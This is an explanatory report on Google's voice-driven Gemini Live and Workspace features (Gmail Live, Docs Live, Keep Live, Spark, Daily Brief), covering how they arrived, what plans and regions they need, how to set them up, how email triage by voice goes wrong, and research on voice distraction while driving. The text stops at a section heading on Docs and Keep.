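# Voice-driven Google Workspace features in Gemini Live: Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Drive and Keep

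## What the voice features are and how they arrived

Google Workspace is Google's set of productivity apps, including Gmail for email, Docs for documents, Sheets for spreadsheets, Drive for storing files, Calendar, and Keep for short notes and lists. Google's vice president for Workspace products writes in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* that it has more than 4 billion users (Kim, 2026). Google also uses the name for the paid plans it sells to companies, schools and other organisations. This report calls an account under such a plan a Workspace business account. Between August and October 2026, Google released features that let people use their voice to search and sort email, draft documents, take notes and delegate longer jobs in these apps.

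Gemini is Google's name for both a family of AI models and the assistant app that runs on them. Gemini Live, the app's mode for spoken conversation, runs on a live dialogue model, which takes in speech and answers in speech with little delay. Google opened Gemini Live to Workspace accounts in May 2025. Google's *Conduct in-depth two-way conversations with Gemini Live* (2025) explained that users could choose among several voices, interrupt an answer to ask for clarification, or change the topic halfway through a reply. The first use Google suggested was brainstorming ideas for a marketing campaign.

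A question about email needs one more step, because the model has to fetch the email before it can answer. It sends a tool call, which is a request to another program such as Gmail's search, and writes its reply from the results. The answer can be wrong if the search returns the wrong message or if the model misreports the right one. The model also uses tool calls for actions, such as asking Gmail to archive a message.

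### Conversation, dictation and fixed commands

Dictation types the words a person says, so "the meeting is on Wednesday, no, Thursday" appears with both days in it. Fixed voice commands work from a list. The program recognises a phrase such as "new paragraph" or "select all" and carries out the action assigned to it. If a phrase isn't on the list, the program ignores it or types it into the document. Google Docs on the computer has offered both dictation and fixed commands for years.

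In a conversation, the model treats speech as a request or as raw material, so the result may share few words with what the person said. Engadget's *Google rolls out AI-powered voice capabilities for Gmail, Docs and Keep* gives an example from Keep, where the voice mode can list groceries under "ingredients for pesto pasta" although the speaker never asked for that heading. The Next Web's *Google wants you to talk to Docs, Keep, and Gmail* (2026) describes a more ambitious example, a demonstration of Docs that Google gave in May 2026. In one unscripted stretch of speech, the user asked for résumé details from Drive, event logistics from an email thread and a few humorous anecdotes. A dictation program would have typed out the request, but the Docs feature had to find the two sources, take the relevant parts from each and write the rest.

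Google has stressed from the start that the features are not simple transcription. Android Authority (2026) reported this claim in May, and in October *Google Docs on Android is getting a Gemini Live-like upgrade* (Gangwar, 2026) explained that users can describe their ideas and the important details without having to speak the text word for word. Journalists have not always made this distinction. Tom's Guide, in *How to use Google’s new "Docs Live" voice feature*, offered to show readers how to "dictate perfect emails" with it.

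The difference matters because dictation and composing produce different kinds of errors. A dictation error is a wrong word, which the speaker can usually spot when rereading the text. A model that composes can leave out a point, take a detail from the wrong email or add one that nobody mentioned, and the faulty sentence will read as smoothly as the correct ones around it.

### Gemini Live and the in-app voice modes

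People can hold these conversations through Gemini Live in the Gemini app, or in a voice mode inside Gmail, Docs or Keep. Google calls these modes Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live. Here, "in-app voice modes" refers to all three.

The names Gmail Live and Gemini Live are easy to confuse, and the screens look alike. 9to5Google's *‘Gmail Live’ is a new way to search emails* (2026) notes that both have the same waveform icon, and describes Gmail Live as very much like Gemini Live but optimised for Gmail. Google's sample questions for the two are also nearly interchangeable. *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (Kim, 2026) suggests asking Gmail Live "What's going on at my kid's school this week?", and *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) suggests asking Gemini Live "Are there any urgent emails from the kids' school today?"

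Either question should produce a spoken summary of the school's emails. Gemini Live can also star, archive or delete the messages, and it can pass a longer job to Spark, Google's agent for background work. Kim presents Gmail Live as a way to find information and doesn't mention any actions on the messages.

Joshi, who directs product management for Gemini Live, gives an example of how much one conversation can cover. A parent making coffee asks what the day looks like. Gemini summarizes the morning's schedule and mentions school newsletters and sports schedules in the inbox. The parent then asks it to create family calendar events from the emailed invitations and include driving times. Gemini hands that job to Spark, which works on it while the parent gets ready. The exchange uses a summary of the day, an inbox search and an agent, without the parent naming any of them. Joshi stresses that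 users never need to figure out which tool to use. That is true within Gemini Live, but a person still has to choose between opening the Gemini app and opening Gmail, and the choice also depends on the subscription plan, country and device.

"In-app" describes where a voice mode opens and where its result appears, not what it can read. Docs Live puts its draft in a document, but with the user's permission, it can draw on Gmail, Drive, Google Chat and the web. Gmail Live searches the inbox.

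In a sentence each, drawn from the accounts by Kim, Joshi and Engadget, the six features are these:

- Gmail Live answers spoken questions from the contents of the inbox, with a transcript on the screen and links to the emails behind the answer.
- Docs Live turns a spoken account of what someone wants to write into a structured first draft.
- Keep Live turns loose, unordered talk into organised notes and lists.
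- Spark is an AI agent, a program that works through the steps of a job without supervision at each one, and it can keep a job going for days or weeks across Docs, Sheets, Drive and the web.
- Daily Brief combines the most important updates from Gmail and Calendar into a summary of the day, which Gemini Live can read aloud.
- Personal Intelligence is the Gemini setting that lets the assistant draw on past chats and on connected Google apps such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube.

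The same announcements cover two other Gmail AI features that don't require speech. AI Inbox is a written page of suggested to-dos and topics to catch up on. AI Overviews in Gmail search answer questions typed in ordinary language. Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's release notes, shows that AI Overviews began reaching business and education accounts on 22 April 2026, after an earlier release to individual subscribers. Gmail could therefore already answer a typed question from several email threads before Gmail Live added two-way speech with follow-up questions.

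### From May to October 2026

Google previewed the in-app voice modes on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, where it also announced Spark and Daily Brief. Docs Live got the most attention. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) contrasted it with the earlier way of creating a document with Gemini, in which the user had to type a precise prompt. With Docs Live, a spoken "brain dump" would be enough. The voice mode in Keep did not yet have its later name, but it already had its main function. 9to5Google's *Docs Live and voice AI in Google Keep let you talk* (2026) described how a person could talk about several things in one session, and Keep would split the talk into separate notes and show them for correction before saving. In the May post, Kim promised the voice modes for that summer, in full for individual subscribers and as a preview for Workspace business customers.

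Gmail Live came first. Google began its beta test in June, according to Engadget. eWeek's *Google Begins Testing Gmail Live Voice Search on Android, iOS* (2026) reported that only a limited number of people in the United States had it, all with access to Google Workspace Experiments, a programme for trying unfinished features.

The Gemini Live release followed on 26 August. Joshi announced four additions: jobs for Spark, a spoken Daily Brief, hands-free control of the inbox, and Personal Intelligence. The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026) noted that Spark and Daily Brief had both arrived at I/O in May, and that the August release added the ability to use them by voice in one unbroken conversation. Joshi introduced the inbox control as a new feature, and the May preview had included nothing equivalent; Gmail's voice mode in that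 preview searched for information and reported it.

On 3 September Google launched Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live for paying individual subscribers. Google had already shown almost everything in the release. Kim's September post repeats two sample questions for Gmail Live from the May post, one about a flight's gate number and one about a child's school. Google had planned a summer preview for business accounts, but now described their access as "coming soon".

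The underlying technology changed twelve days later, on 15 September, when *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced two live dialogue models, described as Google's most advanced yet. The same day, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) named the products that run on the Extended Thinking version, which is meant for complex tasks. Docs is not among them, so Docs Live may use a different model. Reviews based on using Gemini Live in late August, or Gmail Live in the first days of September, therefore describe an older model.

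Google began extending Gmail Live to Workspace business accounts on 15 October, according to Releasebot, and the feature could take up to 15 days to appear for everyone eligible. The October version also shows a card with the source email at every turn of the conversation and lets users pick a voice from within Gmail Live. Mehta (2026) reports in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that the feature is on by default in organisations that use Gemini, and that administrators can switch it off. Gangwar reported on 22 October that Google had begun extending Docs Live to business accounts too. Gangwar's account of the October rollout does not include Keep Live.

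### Google's reasons for turning to voice

Google has given two reasons for centring these products on speech. One is that people will say things they would not bother to type, as The Next Web summarised it in May, so a spoken request can be longer and more complex than a written one. The résumé demonstration illustrates this, although Google chose the example.

The other reason is speed. Joshi wrote in August that speaking a prompt aloud is often the quickest way to get help from Gemini, and that Google knew this speed mattered to people because "63% of users talk to Gemini out loud."

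Joshi does not explain where the figure comes from or exactly what it measures. It could count everyone who has ever spoken to Gemini, including people who tried it once, or only those who used voice regularly over some recent period. "Users" might mean everyone with the Gemini app, only people on phones, or the respondents to a survey. The Next Web restated the figure as a share of "Gemini users", which is the natural reading but does not clarify who was counted.

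It is also unclear what these people were doing. Talking to Gemini out loud could mean having a Gemini Live conversation, dictating a prompt into the text box or asking for a timer. Google distinguishes its new features from the last two, which are older uses of speech. If many people set timers by voice, that would be little evidence of how many want to delete email or draft a proposal that way. The claim about speed needs different evidence, such as a comparison of how long people take to finish the same task by speaking and by typing, which Joshi does not offer.

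## Getting access and choosing where to speak

Access to each feature depends on the user's subscription, phone, language and country and, for work accounts, on the employer's settings. Google sells three AI subscriptions to individuals, listed here from cheapest to most expensive: Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra. The table gives the cheapest subscription that includes each feature, as of late November 2026.

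| Feature | Cheapest personal plan | Device | Language and country | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox control in Gemini Live | Free | Gemini mobile app | Worldwide | 26 August 2026 |
| Personal Intelligence in Gemini Live | Free | Gemini mobile app | English, US only | 26 August 2026 |
| Daily Brief in Gemini Live | Plus | Gemini mobile app | US only | 26 August 2026 |
| Spark in Gemini Live | Pro | Gemini mobile app | US only | 26 August 2026 |
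| Gmail Live | Plus | Android phones and iOS | American English, US only | 3 September 2026; business accounts from 15 October |
| Docs Live | Pro | Android and iOS | English; no country limit in Google's posts | 3 September 2026; business accounts from 21 October |
| Keep Live | Plus | Android | No limit in Google's launch post | 3 September 2026; business accounts "coming soon" |

### What the plans cost

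AI Plus costs $4.99 a month in the United States and includes 400 GB of storage. It previously cost $7.99 with 200 GB, and some articles still give the old price. 9to5Google reported both changes, and Google's sales page for the plan also lists 400 GB.

AI Pro costs $19.99. Digital Applied (2026) took that price from Google's subscription page on 23 May 2026 and warned that many earlier articles had given it as about $30. PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans* reported in May that the more expensive of the two Ultra versions had dropped from $250 to $200 a month, with a usage limit in the Gemini app 20 times higher than Pro's. Neither Ultra version adds voice features beyond Pro's, so the reason to pay for Ultra is heavier use.

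Someone in the US can get Gmail Live, Keep Live and the spoken Daily Brief for $4.99 a month, and add Docs Live and Spark for another $15. Google sells the plans in more than 150 countries and territories, but three of the five paid features in the table are for US users only. A Plus subscriber in another country may get only one of the five, Keep Live, and only with an Android device.

### Where the reports disagree

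Plus is enough for Keep Live, so a person who wanted only that feature would waste $15 a month by buying Pro. tbreak, a technology news site, wrongly reported that Keep Live required Pro or Ultra. Kim included Plus in Google's launch post, and 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (2026) added Plus to its list in an update.

Whether free accounts can use Docs Live is less certain. PhoneArena's *Google releases "Live" versions of Docs, Gmail, and Keep with voice capabilities* described a limited preview for free accounts in the US. Google's launch post does not mention one. Its 21 October announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes* (2026), doesn't either, and again lists only Pro and Ultra for individuals. Google could be running a small test without advertising it, but free users can't count on being included. Those in the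 US can check by looking for the "Create with voice" option in the Docs app.

Keep Live launched only on Android, and there has been no sign of an iPhone version since. Google's weekly summaries of Workspace announcements from 30 October to 27 November, collected in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), do not mention Keep Live. These summaries are written for organisations, so they might not cover a release meant for individual subscribers. iPhone owners can try asking Gemini Live to make a note instead, because it can use Keep.

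The reports on countries conflict too. Thurrott (2026) wrote that inbox control and Personal Intelligence were going to all Gemini Live users worldwide, and that only Daily Brief and Spark were restricted to the US. Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* states that Personal Intelligence, which personalises answers from past chats and connected apps, works in Gemini Live only in English and only in the US. The table follows the help page. Google does not apply that restriction to ordinary tasks in connected apps, such as adding a calendar event, so a user in Canada or India should still be able to ask for help with email. But Google is adding support for these apps gradually, and some accounts may not have it yet.

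9to5Google reported at launch that Gmail Live was available in English worldwide. Google's later post of 15 October, which Releasebot reproduces, limits the feature to users in the US whose language is American English. Google may have written that note for business customers, but the same post lists Plus, Pro and Ultra among the eligible plans. People outside the US may still find the Live icon in Gmail, but the September reports aren't a good enough reason to subscribe.

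Subscribers abroad have a typed alternative in Gmail search's AI Overviews. In September, Google extended these to paid plans worldwide for people who use Gmail in English, except for personal accounts in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan.

### Setting up Gemini Live

Gemini Live can't look in the inbox until the user connects the relevant app, so it makes sense to do that before starting a conversation. With a personal account, the steps on Google's help page are these:

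1. Open the Gemini app, tap Menu and then Settings.
2. Tap "Personal intelligence", then "Connected apps".
3. Turn on the apps Gemini may use. Gmail has no entry of its own in Google's list and comes under "Google Workspace". Calendar, Keep and Tasks have separate entries.
4. Decide whether to leave Memory on. It lets Gemini draw on past chats.
5. Go back to the main screen and tap Live at the bottom, or swipe left. On Android, saying "Hey Google, let's talk Live" also works.
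6. Follow the instructions that appear the first time, and start talking.

A good first question is one the user can already answer, such as the time of tomorrow's first appointment. If a request needs an app that isn't connected, the user has to connect it, reopen Gemini Live and ask again.

Gemini Live won't start on a locked phone, so anyone who plans to talk while cooking or walking needs to start the conversation before the screen locks. The conversation continues after that only if "Gemini on lock screen" is on; otherwise Gemini puts it on hold. To keep talking while using another app, Android users also need to allow notifications for "Live with Gemini", under Google in the phone's notification settings.

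The Hold button pauses the conversation and turns off the microphone, while Mute turns off only the microphone and lets Gemini keep speaking, which is useful during a long summary in a noisy room. If background voices keep interrupting Gemini, users can turn off "Interrupt Live responses" in the settings and tap the screen to interrupt instead. Captions are available from the top right of the Live screen, and a transcript appears when the chat ends.

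Work and school accounts can currently use only Calendar, Keep and Tasks in Gemini Live, and the organisation's administrator has to enable those apps first. Employees can't use Gemini Live to search or tidy a work inbox, whatever plan the company has, but they can ask spoken questions about work email in Gmail Live.

### Opening the voice modes in Gmail, Docs and Keep

In the Gmail app on Android phones and iOS, the user taps the Live icon in the search bar and, the first time, allows microphone access. Mehta points out that this doesn't yet work on Android tablets.

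In Docs, the user opens the mobile app, taps the new-document button at the bottom right and chooses "Create with voice". HelenTech's *Google ドキュメントの Docs Live、Workspace ユーザー向けに展開。現時点では英語のみ* (2026) gives the same steps and notes that Docs Live understands only English for now. Google has not given a date for other languages.

Keep Live works inside the Keep app on Android, where it can start new notes or add to existing ones.

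If the icon or menu option is missing, the most likely causes are the wrong account or, for Gmail Live, the wrong language setting. Many people have a personal and a work account on the same phone, and the subscription may belong to the one they aren't using. Under Google's rule for Gmail Live, a subscriber in Texas who uses Gmail in Spanish or British English would not qualify. If the account, plan and language are all right, the remaining possibilities are an unsupported device, a release that hasn't reached the account yet or, at work, an administrator's setting.

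### Workspace business accounts

Gmail Live is included in more Google Workspace editions than Docs Live. It comes with Business Starter, Standard and Plus; Enterprise Starter, Standard and Plus; Frontline Plus; and Workspace for Nonprofits. Organisations can also get it through an add-on: Gemini Business, Gemini Enterprise, AI Expanded Access, AI Ultra Access or, for schools, Google AI Pro for Education.

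Docs Live comes with the Standard and Plus editions of Business and Enterprise, and with the AI Expanded Access and Google AI Pro for Education add-ons. A company on Business Starter can therefore ask questions aloud about its inbox but can't draft documents by voice. The US restriction on Gmail Live also applies to business accounts.

Gmail Live reached organisations gradually, whereas Docs Live was available to all eligible organisations on the day of the announcement. Some organisations choose to receive new Workspace features later than others, but Google gave them the same timetable as the rest for both releases.

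Gmail Live is on by default, and so is Docs Live for anyone who has Gemini in Docs. Gmail Live also follows the administrator's existing "smart features" settings, which let Google use the content of email and files for automated help.

When Gemini Live reached work accounts in May 2025, it came with the Gemini app, and administrators had no separate control over it (Google, 2025). Turning off Gemini in Gmail therefore doesn't turn off Gemini Live, and an administrator who wants to remove Gemini Live may have to withdraw the whole Gemini app. This matters less for email, because work accounts can't use Gmail in Gemini Live.

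In November, under the heading "Expanding Gemini in Gmail to more Google Workspace users", Google (2026) announced two features for all Workspace users aged 18 and over. One puts a summary at the top of long email threads. The other is the basic version of Help me write, which drafts an email from a short prompt but does not personalise it. Neither involves a spoken conversation, and the list of editions with Gmail Live stayed the same, though the announcement could be mistaken for a wider release of Gmail Live. The rollout began on 10 November, and the features could take up to 15 days to appear. They are on by default, and either the user or the administrator can turn them off.

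Keep Live is the only voice mode that Google has promised to business accounts but has not yet announced as released to them. Employees can instead dictate shopping lists or meeting actions to Keep through Gemini Live, if their administrator has enabled it.

### What works without a subscription

Free users can use Gemini Live, including the inbox control that Google added in August. They can therefore manage email by voice in Gemini Live without paying, but need a subscription just to search it in Gmail Live. In the US, free users can also turn on Personal Intelligence.

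Thread summaries and basic Help me write are also available to personal account holders who are at least 18 and have smart features turned on in Gmail. An older Google help page, *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, limited both features to the US for people without a paid plan. In November, Google neither repeated that restriction nor said it had lifted it, so free users in other countries will have to check whether the features appear in their own Gmail.

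Docs still has ordinary dictation, called voice typing. Google's *Type & edit with your voice* lists many supported languages, including Swahili, Tamil, Urdu, Vietnamese and Zulu. Spoken commands for editing and formatting work only when the account and the document are both in English. Voice typing is the better choice for someone who writes in Tamil, even if they pay for Pro, because Docs Live would not support Tamil.

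### Which one to use

- To find a fact in an email, such as a gate number or an order's status, use Gmail Live. Its source cards make checking quick. Gemini Live is the free alternative for personal accounts, and the better choice if the answer might be in the calendar.
- To clear out mail, use Gemini Live with a personal account. On a work account there is no equivalent, and the employee has to do the sorting by hand in Gmail.
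- To draft something longer than a few lines, use Docs Live. Google advises naming the kind of document at the start, for example a meeting summary or a project proposal.
- To jot down a list, use Keep Live on an Android phone. On an iPhone or a work account, connect Keep to Gemini Live and ask for the note there.
- For a job that has to continue after the conversation ends, ask Gemini Live to give it to Spark. This needs at least AI Pro and, for now, a user in the US.

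## Searching and sorting Gmail by voice

Gmail Live and Gemini Live can both find email but, going by Google's descriptions, only Gemini Live can also star, archive or delete it. This is consistent with Gmail Live's screen, which in October had only two controls, one to mute the microphone and one to end the conversation (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Gmail Live may soon gain some new voices, courtesy of Gemini*).

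Neither Joshi nor Kim mentions writing or sending replies by voice, and neither does Google's help page for connecting Gemini to Workspace. That page also leaves out starring, archiving and deleting, though, so it may be out of date. For now, Gmail's own tools are the better option for help with a reply. On a computer, the Gemini side panel can suggest replies and draft new messages, although Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* says AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US may no longer see it. Another option is to ask Gemini Live to word the reply aloud, then copy the text from the transcript into Gmail.

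Deletion is the newest and riskiest of these abilities, and Gemini Live gained it in August. Before then, an Android Authority writer put "It can't delete emails" first in a list of basic features Gemini lacked. In March, Gmail's head, Blake Barnes, told Fortune (2026) that Google planned a careful "progression" in how far AI could act for users.

### Asking Gmail Live a question

Tapping the Live icon opens a full-screen page with a greeting and a changing set of suggested questions. *Gmail Live now in testing on Android and iOS* (Li, 2026) reports "What are my upcoming travel dates?" as one of the suggestions. Engadget's example, "When is my kid's next school event?", is a good question for tracing the process from start to finish.

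1. The parent asks the question, and a transcript of it appears on the screen.
2. The model interprets the request. It has to work out which school the child attends and take "next" to mean the first date after today.
3. It searches the inbox. The answer may be spread over several email threads, and Mehta reports that Gmail Live can combine them.
4. It reads the messages it found and chooses a date. If a newsletter gives one date and a later email moves the event, it should use the later email.
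5. After a short wait, it speaks the answer and shows it on the screen with the source email.
6. The parent asks, "Does he need to bring anything for the field trip?" The model has to connect "he" with the child from the first question. The packing list may be in a different email, which would require a second search.

Kim doesn't explain how Gmail Live carries out steps 2 to 4, but no program could answer the question without them. The parent can't see these steps. The transcript shows whether the app transcribed the words correctly, and the source email shows where the answer came from, but nothing on the screen shows which other emails the model skipped.

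The parent can interrupt Gmail Live at any point. If it starts describing an event at the wrong school, saying "No, the primary school" should be enough to redirect it. The parent can also change the subject without starting a new session. However, the unreleased version that Rao and AssembleDebug tried showed a warning that changing the voice would restart Gmail Live and lose the conversation so far.

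A narrow question is easier to check than a broad one. If a parent asks "What's going on at school?", there could be a dozen correct answers, and the parent wouldn't know if one were missing. "What time does Thursday's parents' evening start, according to the newest email from the school?" has one answer, which the parent can check against the email.

Journalists have published little about using Gmail Live, and their impressions differ. A writer for Droid Life (2026) spent five minutes with the June beta and asked about orders for pickleball paddles the writer had sold, promotional emails from a place the family had visited on holiday, and changes to a child's swimming schedule. The writer reported no wrong answers, but got "basic recap-style info" and thought that talking to an AI agent just to fetch it was mostly pointless. Rao and AssembleDebug wrote in October that the feature "works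 well right now". Neither account gives a count of right and wrong answers, so neither shows how reliable the feature is.

eWeek points out that typing can still be faster for a simple lookup. Someone who knows that the airline's name will bring up the booking can type it and read the gate number without waiting for a spoken reply.

### Starting with the Daily Brief

Gemini Live doesn't display an inbox, so users need another way to start a conversation about email. They can, for example, ask, "What's my daily brief?" The brief draws on Gmail, Calendar and past Gemini chats.

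The written version has three parts, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*. "Top of mind" contains tasks that need attention soon, "FYI" has other items with dates attached, and "Looking ahead" suggests next steps towards longer-term goals. Gemini generates these suggestions itself, but a listener could mistake one for a request from a colleague or a school. When an item sounds unfamiliar, it helps to ask, "Which email is that from?" In the written brief, the user can tap More below the item to see its source.

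Google generates the brief once each morning, at a time users can't set, according to the product page. A school's 11 a.m. message about early closing therefore won't be in that day's brief. To find it, a user can ask "Any new emails since this morning?", which sends Gemini to the inbox itself.

Users can mark an item as complete or dismiss it, which helps Gemini choose future items. Google's instructions don't mention whether this affects the email the item came from, so users who also want that email out of the inbox may need to archive it separately.

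Daily Brief is in English, and users must be 18 or over, be in the US, and have a personal account with Google Workspace connected and the Memory setting on. 9to5Google reported in September that Google was making Daily Brief free in the US, and Thurrott lists Gemini Live as one of the places to get it. The spoken version may therefore no longer require AI Plus, and free users can check whether they have it before paying.

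Daily Brief has had more favorable reviews than Gmail Live. Thurrott's writer used it for several months and found it "surprisingly useful", and Android Central's *I finally found a Gemini feature I love* credits it with changing the writer's morning routine. These reviews are better evidence that the brief is pleasant to use than that it is complete, because the reviewers would have had to read the rest of their email to find out what it left out.

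### Sorting 20 messages with Gemini Live

Suppose a parent has 20 new messages in a personal Gmail account. Three need action today: the school wants a consent form, an airline has moved a flight, and a plumber needs an appointment confirmed. Five should stay in the inbox, including a shop receipt. Four can go into the archive, and the other eight are promotions from three shops, one of which also sent the receipt.

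This example is invented, and the times are estimates. They assume that Gemini speaks about 150 words a minute and uses about 12 words to give a message's sender and subject.

| Step | Spoken request | What to check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Go through my new emails in Gmail. Give me the sender and subject of each one." | Count the messages against the 20 in the inbox. | 1 min 45 s |
| 2 | "Which of those need something from me today, and what does each one ask for?" | Compare the answer with the subjects from step 1. | 45 s |
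| 3 | "Star the ones from the school, the airline and the plumber, and tell me which you starred." | Listen for all three names. | 20 s |
| 4 | "Archive the two newsletters and the two delivery notices, and tell me which you archived." | Listen for four subjects. | 20 s |
| 5 | "List everything from the three shops. Don't delete anything yet." Then: "Keep the receipt and delete the other eight." | Listen for anything that isn't a promotion. | 55 s |
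| 6 | None. Open Gmail. | Eight messages should remain in the inbox, three of them starred. | 30 s |

The first request mentions Gmail because Google advises users to name the service or the type of content when they start a conversation. Follow-up requests don't need the name. The parent counts the emails because Google says Gemini can't. If Gemini gives a total, such as 20 new messages, it could be wrong.

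Gemini makes two mistakes in this example. In step 2, it includes a shop's "ends tonight" sale among the urgent messages but leaves out the plumber's email, which asks for a reply "when you get a moment" and mentions today's deadline only in the last line. The parent notices the omission because the plumber's name came up in step 1. In step 5, Gemini lists nine messages from the three shops instead of eight because it includes the receipt.

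The process takes about 4 minutes 35 seconds. The same work on screen might take 2 minutes 15 seconds: three seconds to read each sender and subject, 15 seconds for each of the three urgent messages, and two seconds for each of the 15 messages to star, archive or delete. Voice takes about twice as long because the parent has to hear the list one item at a time instead of skimming it.

The parent could cut the spoken version to about two minutes, as fast as using the screen, by leaving out step 1 and the list in step 5. But then the plumber wouldn't get a reply, and the receipt would disappear with the promotions. Sorting by voice makes most sense when the parent's hands are busy and the extra minutes don't matter, for example while making breakfast.

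If Gemini can't reach the inbox, the first thing to check is the connection, followed by two settings that must both be on: "Keep Activity" in Gemini and "Smart features in other Google products" in Gmail.

### Deleting messages and getting them back

Google's instructions for Gemini Live don't mention a confirmation before it deletes an email. Thurrott reports that Spark, the background agent, always needs a person's approval for online payments and other sensitive actions, but doesn't say that this rule covers deletions in Gemini Live. It is safer to assume that "delete" will take effect immediately. Asking for a list first, as in step 5, adds a check in case Gemini Live doesn't ask for confirmation.

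When Gemini Live is open on the phone's screen, the user can reverse a mistake by tapping Undo or asking Gemini to undo the action. Google warns that undoing an action doesn't yet work while Gemini Live is running in the background, so the user has to open Gmail to correct a mistake there.

Gmail normally moves deleted messages to Trash and permanently removes them after 30 days. To recover one, the user opens Trash from the Gmail menu, selects the message and moves it back to the inbox. Joshi doesn't specify whether messages deleted by voice also go to Trash. A user can check by asking Gemini Live to delete a message they don't need and then looking for it in Trash.

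Archiving is better than deleting when you're unsure about a message. An archived message leaves the inbox but stays in All Mail, where a search can still find it. Gmail doesn't delete it after 30 days, as it does with messages in Trash.

Email threads add another risk because Gmail usually groups a message with its replies, and deleting the group deletes everything in it. Google's posts don't make clear whether "delete the last email from the plumber" would remove one message or the whole exchange, including the price quote from two weeks earlier. Users may want to check Trash after the first few deletions to see how much was removed.

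### How mistakes show themselves

Google warns that Gemini can invent an answer, or take one from an older email when a more recent one exists. It advises users to open the sources listed after the response. Barnes told Fortune that Google relies heavily on test sets to check its AI's output against many kinds of input, and that citations in AI Overviews let users check the original. Kim and Joshi don't give an error rate for either voice feature, so users have to judge each answer themselves.

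The date on the source email usually shows whether an answer is outdated. If an inbox contains a flight confirmation from March and a schedule change from last week, Gemini will sound just as confident using the March email as the newer one. The user can check without looking at the screen by asking, "What's the date on that email?" Even the newest email may list the wrong gate, because airports change gates after airlines send their messages, so the airline's app or the departure board is a better final check.

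A voice search may confuse two senders who share a name. Someone with a colleague and a landlord both called Daniel may ask "What did Daniel say about Friday?" and hear the wrong man's plans, or a mix of the two. Including a surname or topic in the question makes this less likely. The sender's name and address reveal a mix-up, and the source card on Gmail Live's screen should make clear which Daniel wrote the email.

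A missed message is harder to detect, because a summary of four school emails sounds complete even if there were five. One predictable cause is that Gemini can't read images in Gmail. If a school sends its events as a picture of a poster, Gemini won't have the dates and may report that nothing is happening that week. When a missed date would matter, users can search Gmail for the sender's name and look through the results.

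When Gemini calls a message "urgent", it is guessing from the wording, sender and dates. Shops write "last chance" and scammers write "your account will close today" to make people hurry, while a landlord's notice about access to a flat may contain no such phrase. Users can ask Gemini why it chose a message to learn what the guess is based on. An answer like "the school needs the form by 3 p.m." is a good reason to act, while "the subject line says final notice" is a reason to open the email and look.

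Gemini may delete more emails than the user intended without anything in the conversation showing it. "Delete the emails from the shoe shop" is a clear request, but a model that follows it exactly will also delete the receipt and the returns label. The user may not notice until weeks later, when they want to return the shoes and the emails may no longer be in Trash.

### Voice email and driving

Joshi calls the inbox control "hands-free", and eWeek mentions that voice search could be convenient while driving. Drivers need to keep their attention on the road as well as their hands on the wheel, and researchers have studied how voice email affects attention since before today's AI models existed.

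In 2013, David Strayer and colleagues compared everyday tasks in a laboratory, in a driving simulator and in a car on residential streets in Salt Lake City. They rated mental distraction on a scale from 1 to 5. According to *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, driving with no other task set the bottom of the scale, and the researchers used OSPAN, a demanding test of arithmetic and memory, to calibrate it. Listening to the radio was in category 1, and conversation with a passenger or on a phone was in category 2. Using a speech-to-text email system was in category 3, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014), which funded the work. Strayer told WFSU (2013) that using the email system was the most distracting of the everyday activities they tested.

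The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Smartphone and the Driver's Cognitive Workload* (2015) tested Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. Thirty-one drivers used them to make calls and choose music, and 34 used them for text messages. Distraction was moderate to high overall, and in many instances close to the level of the OSPAN test. Some of it lasted for up to 20 seconds after the driver had finished. A companion study of ten 2015 car models, covered by Digital Trends, found that it lasted 15 to 27 seconds. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 300 metres in 27 seconds.

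These results may not apply to Gemini Live. In the 2015 research, distraction rose with the number of errors an assistant made, the time a task took and the complexity of the system. An assistant that understands ordinary speech on the first attempt should therefore distract the driver less than one that needs commands repeated.

The most relevant newer evidence fits that expectation. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) had 32 licensed drivers complete five tasks on real roads, comparing Gemini Live with hands-free phone calls, on-screen navigation directions and the OSPAN test. They tracked the drivers' eyes, asked them how hard each task felt and used a detection response task, which measures mental load by how slowly drivers respond to a repeated signal. Gemini Live's demands were comparable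 to those of a hands-free call, and mental load stayed stable through long conversations. They concluded that the results supported safe use of such assistants in cars.

That conclusion depends partly on how safe a hands-free call is. Monk and colleagues treat it as an established, low-risk benchmark. *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* cites research in which phone use made a crash four times as likely, and the increase was similar for hand-held and hands-free phones. If that research is right, a voice assistant can match a hands-free call and still add considerable danger. The Gemini Live study measured attention and workload, and its 32 drivers would be far too few to measure a difference in crashes.

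The study also came out in January 2026, seven months before Google added inbox control to Gemini Live. Holding nine subject lines in mind and deciding which to delete may demand more of a driver than the conversations in the study did. The 2013 result for voice email doesn't settle this, because the technology was so different.

Choosing when to speak may help to some extent. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) describes a voice assistant that stayed silent until the driver said "Hey, CARA", and suggests that this could let people save conversation for easier stretches of road. A driver can also choose when to ask Gemini Live a question, but a summary of 20 emails may still be playing when the car reaches a junction. Asking for "just the most important one, in one sentence" gets a shorter answer.

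The safeguards against mistakes are also weaker in a car. The driver has to look at the phone to check a source email, and can't undo an action by voice if the phone is showing a map while Gemini Live runs in the background. A driver who wants to use Gemini Live anyway should ask only a short question on a quiet road, and wait until the car is parked to archive or delete emails.

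## Drafting in Docs and taking notes in Keep by voice

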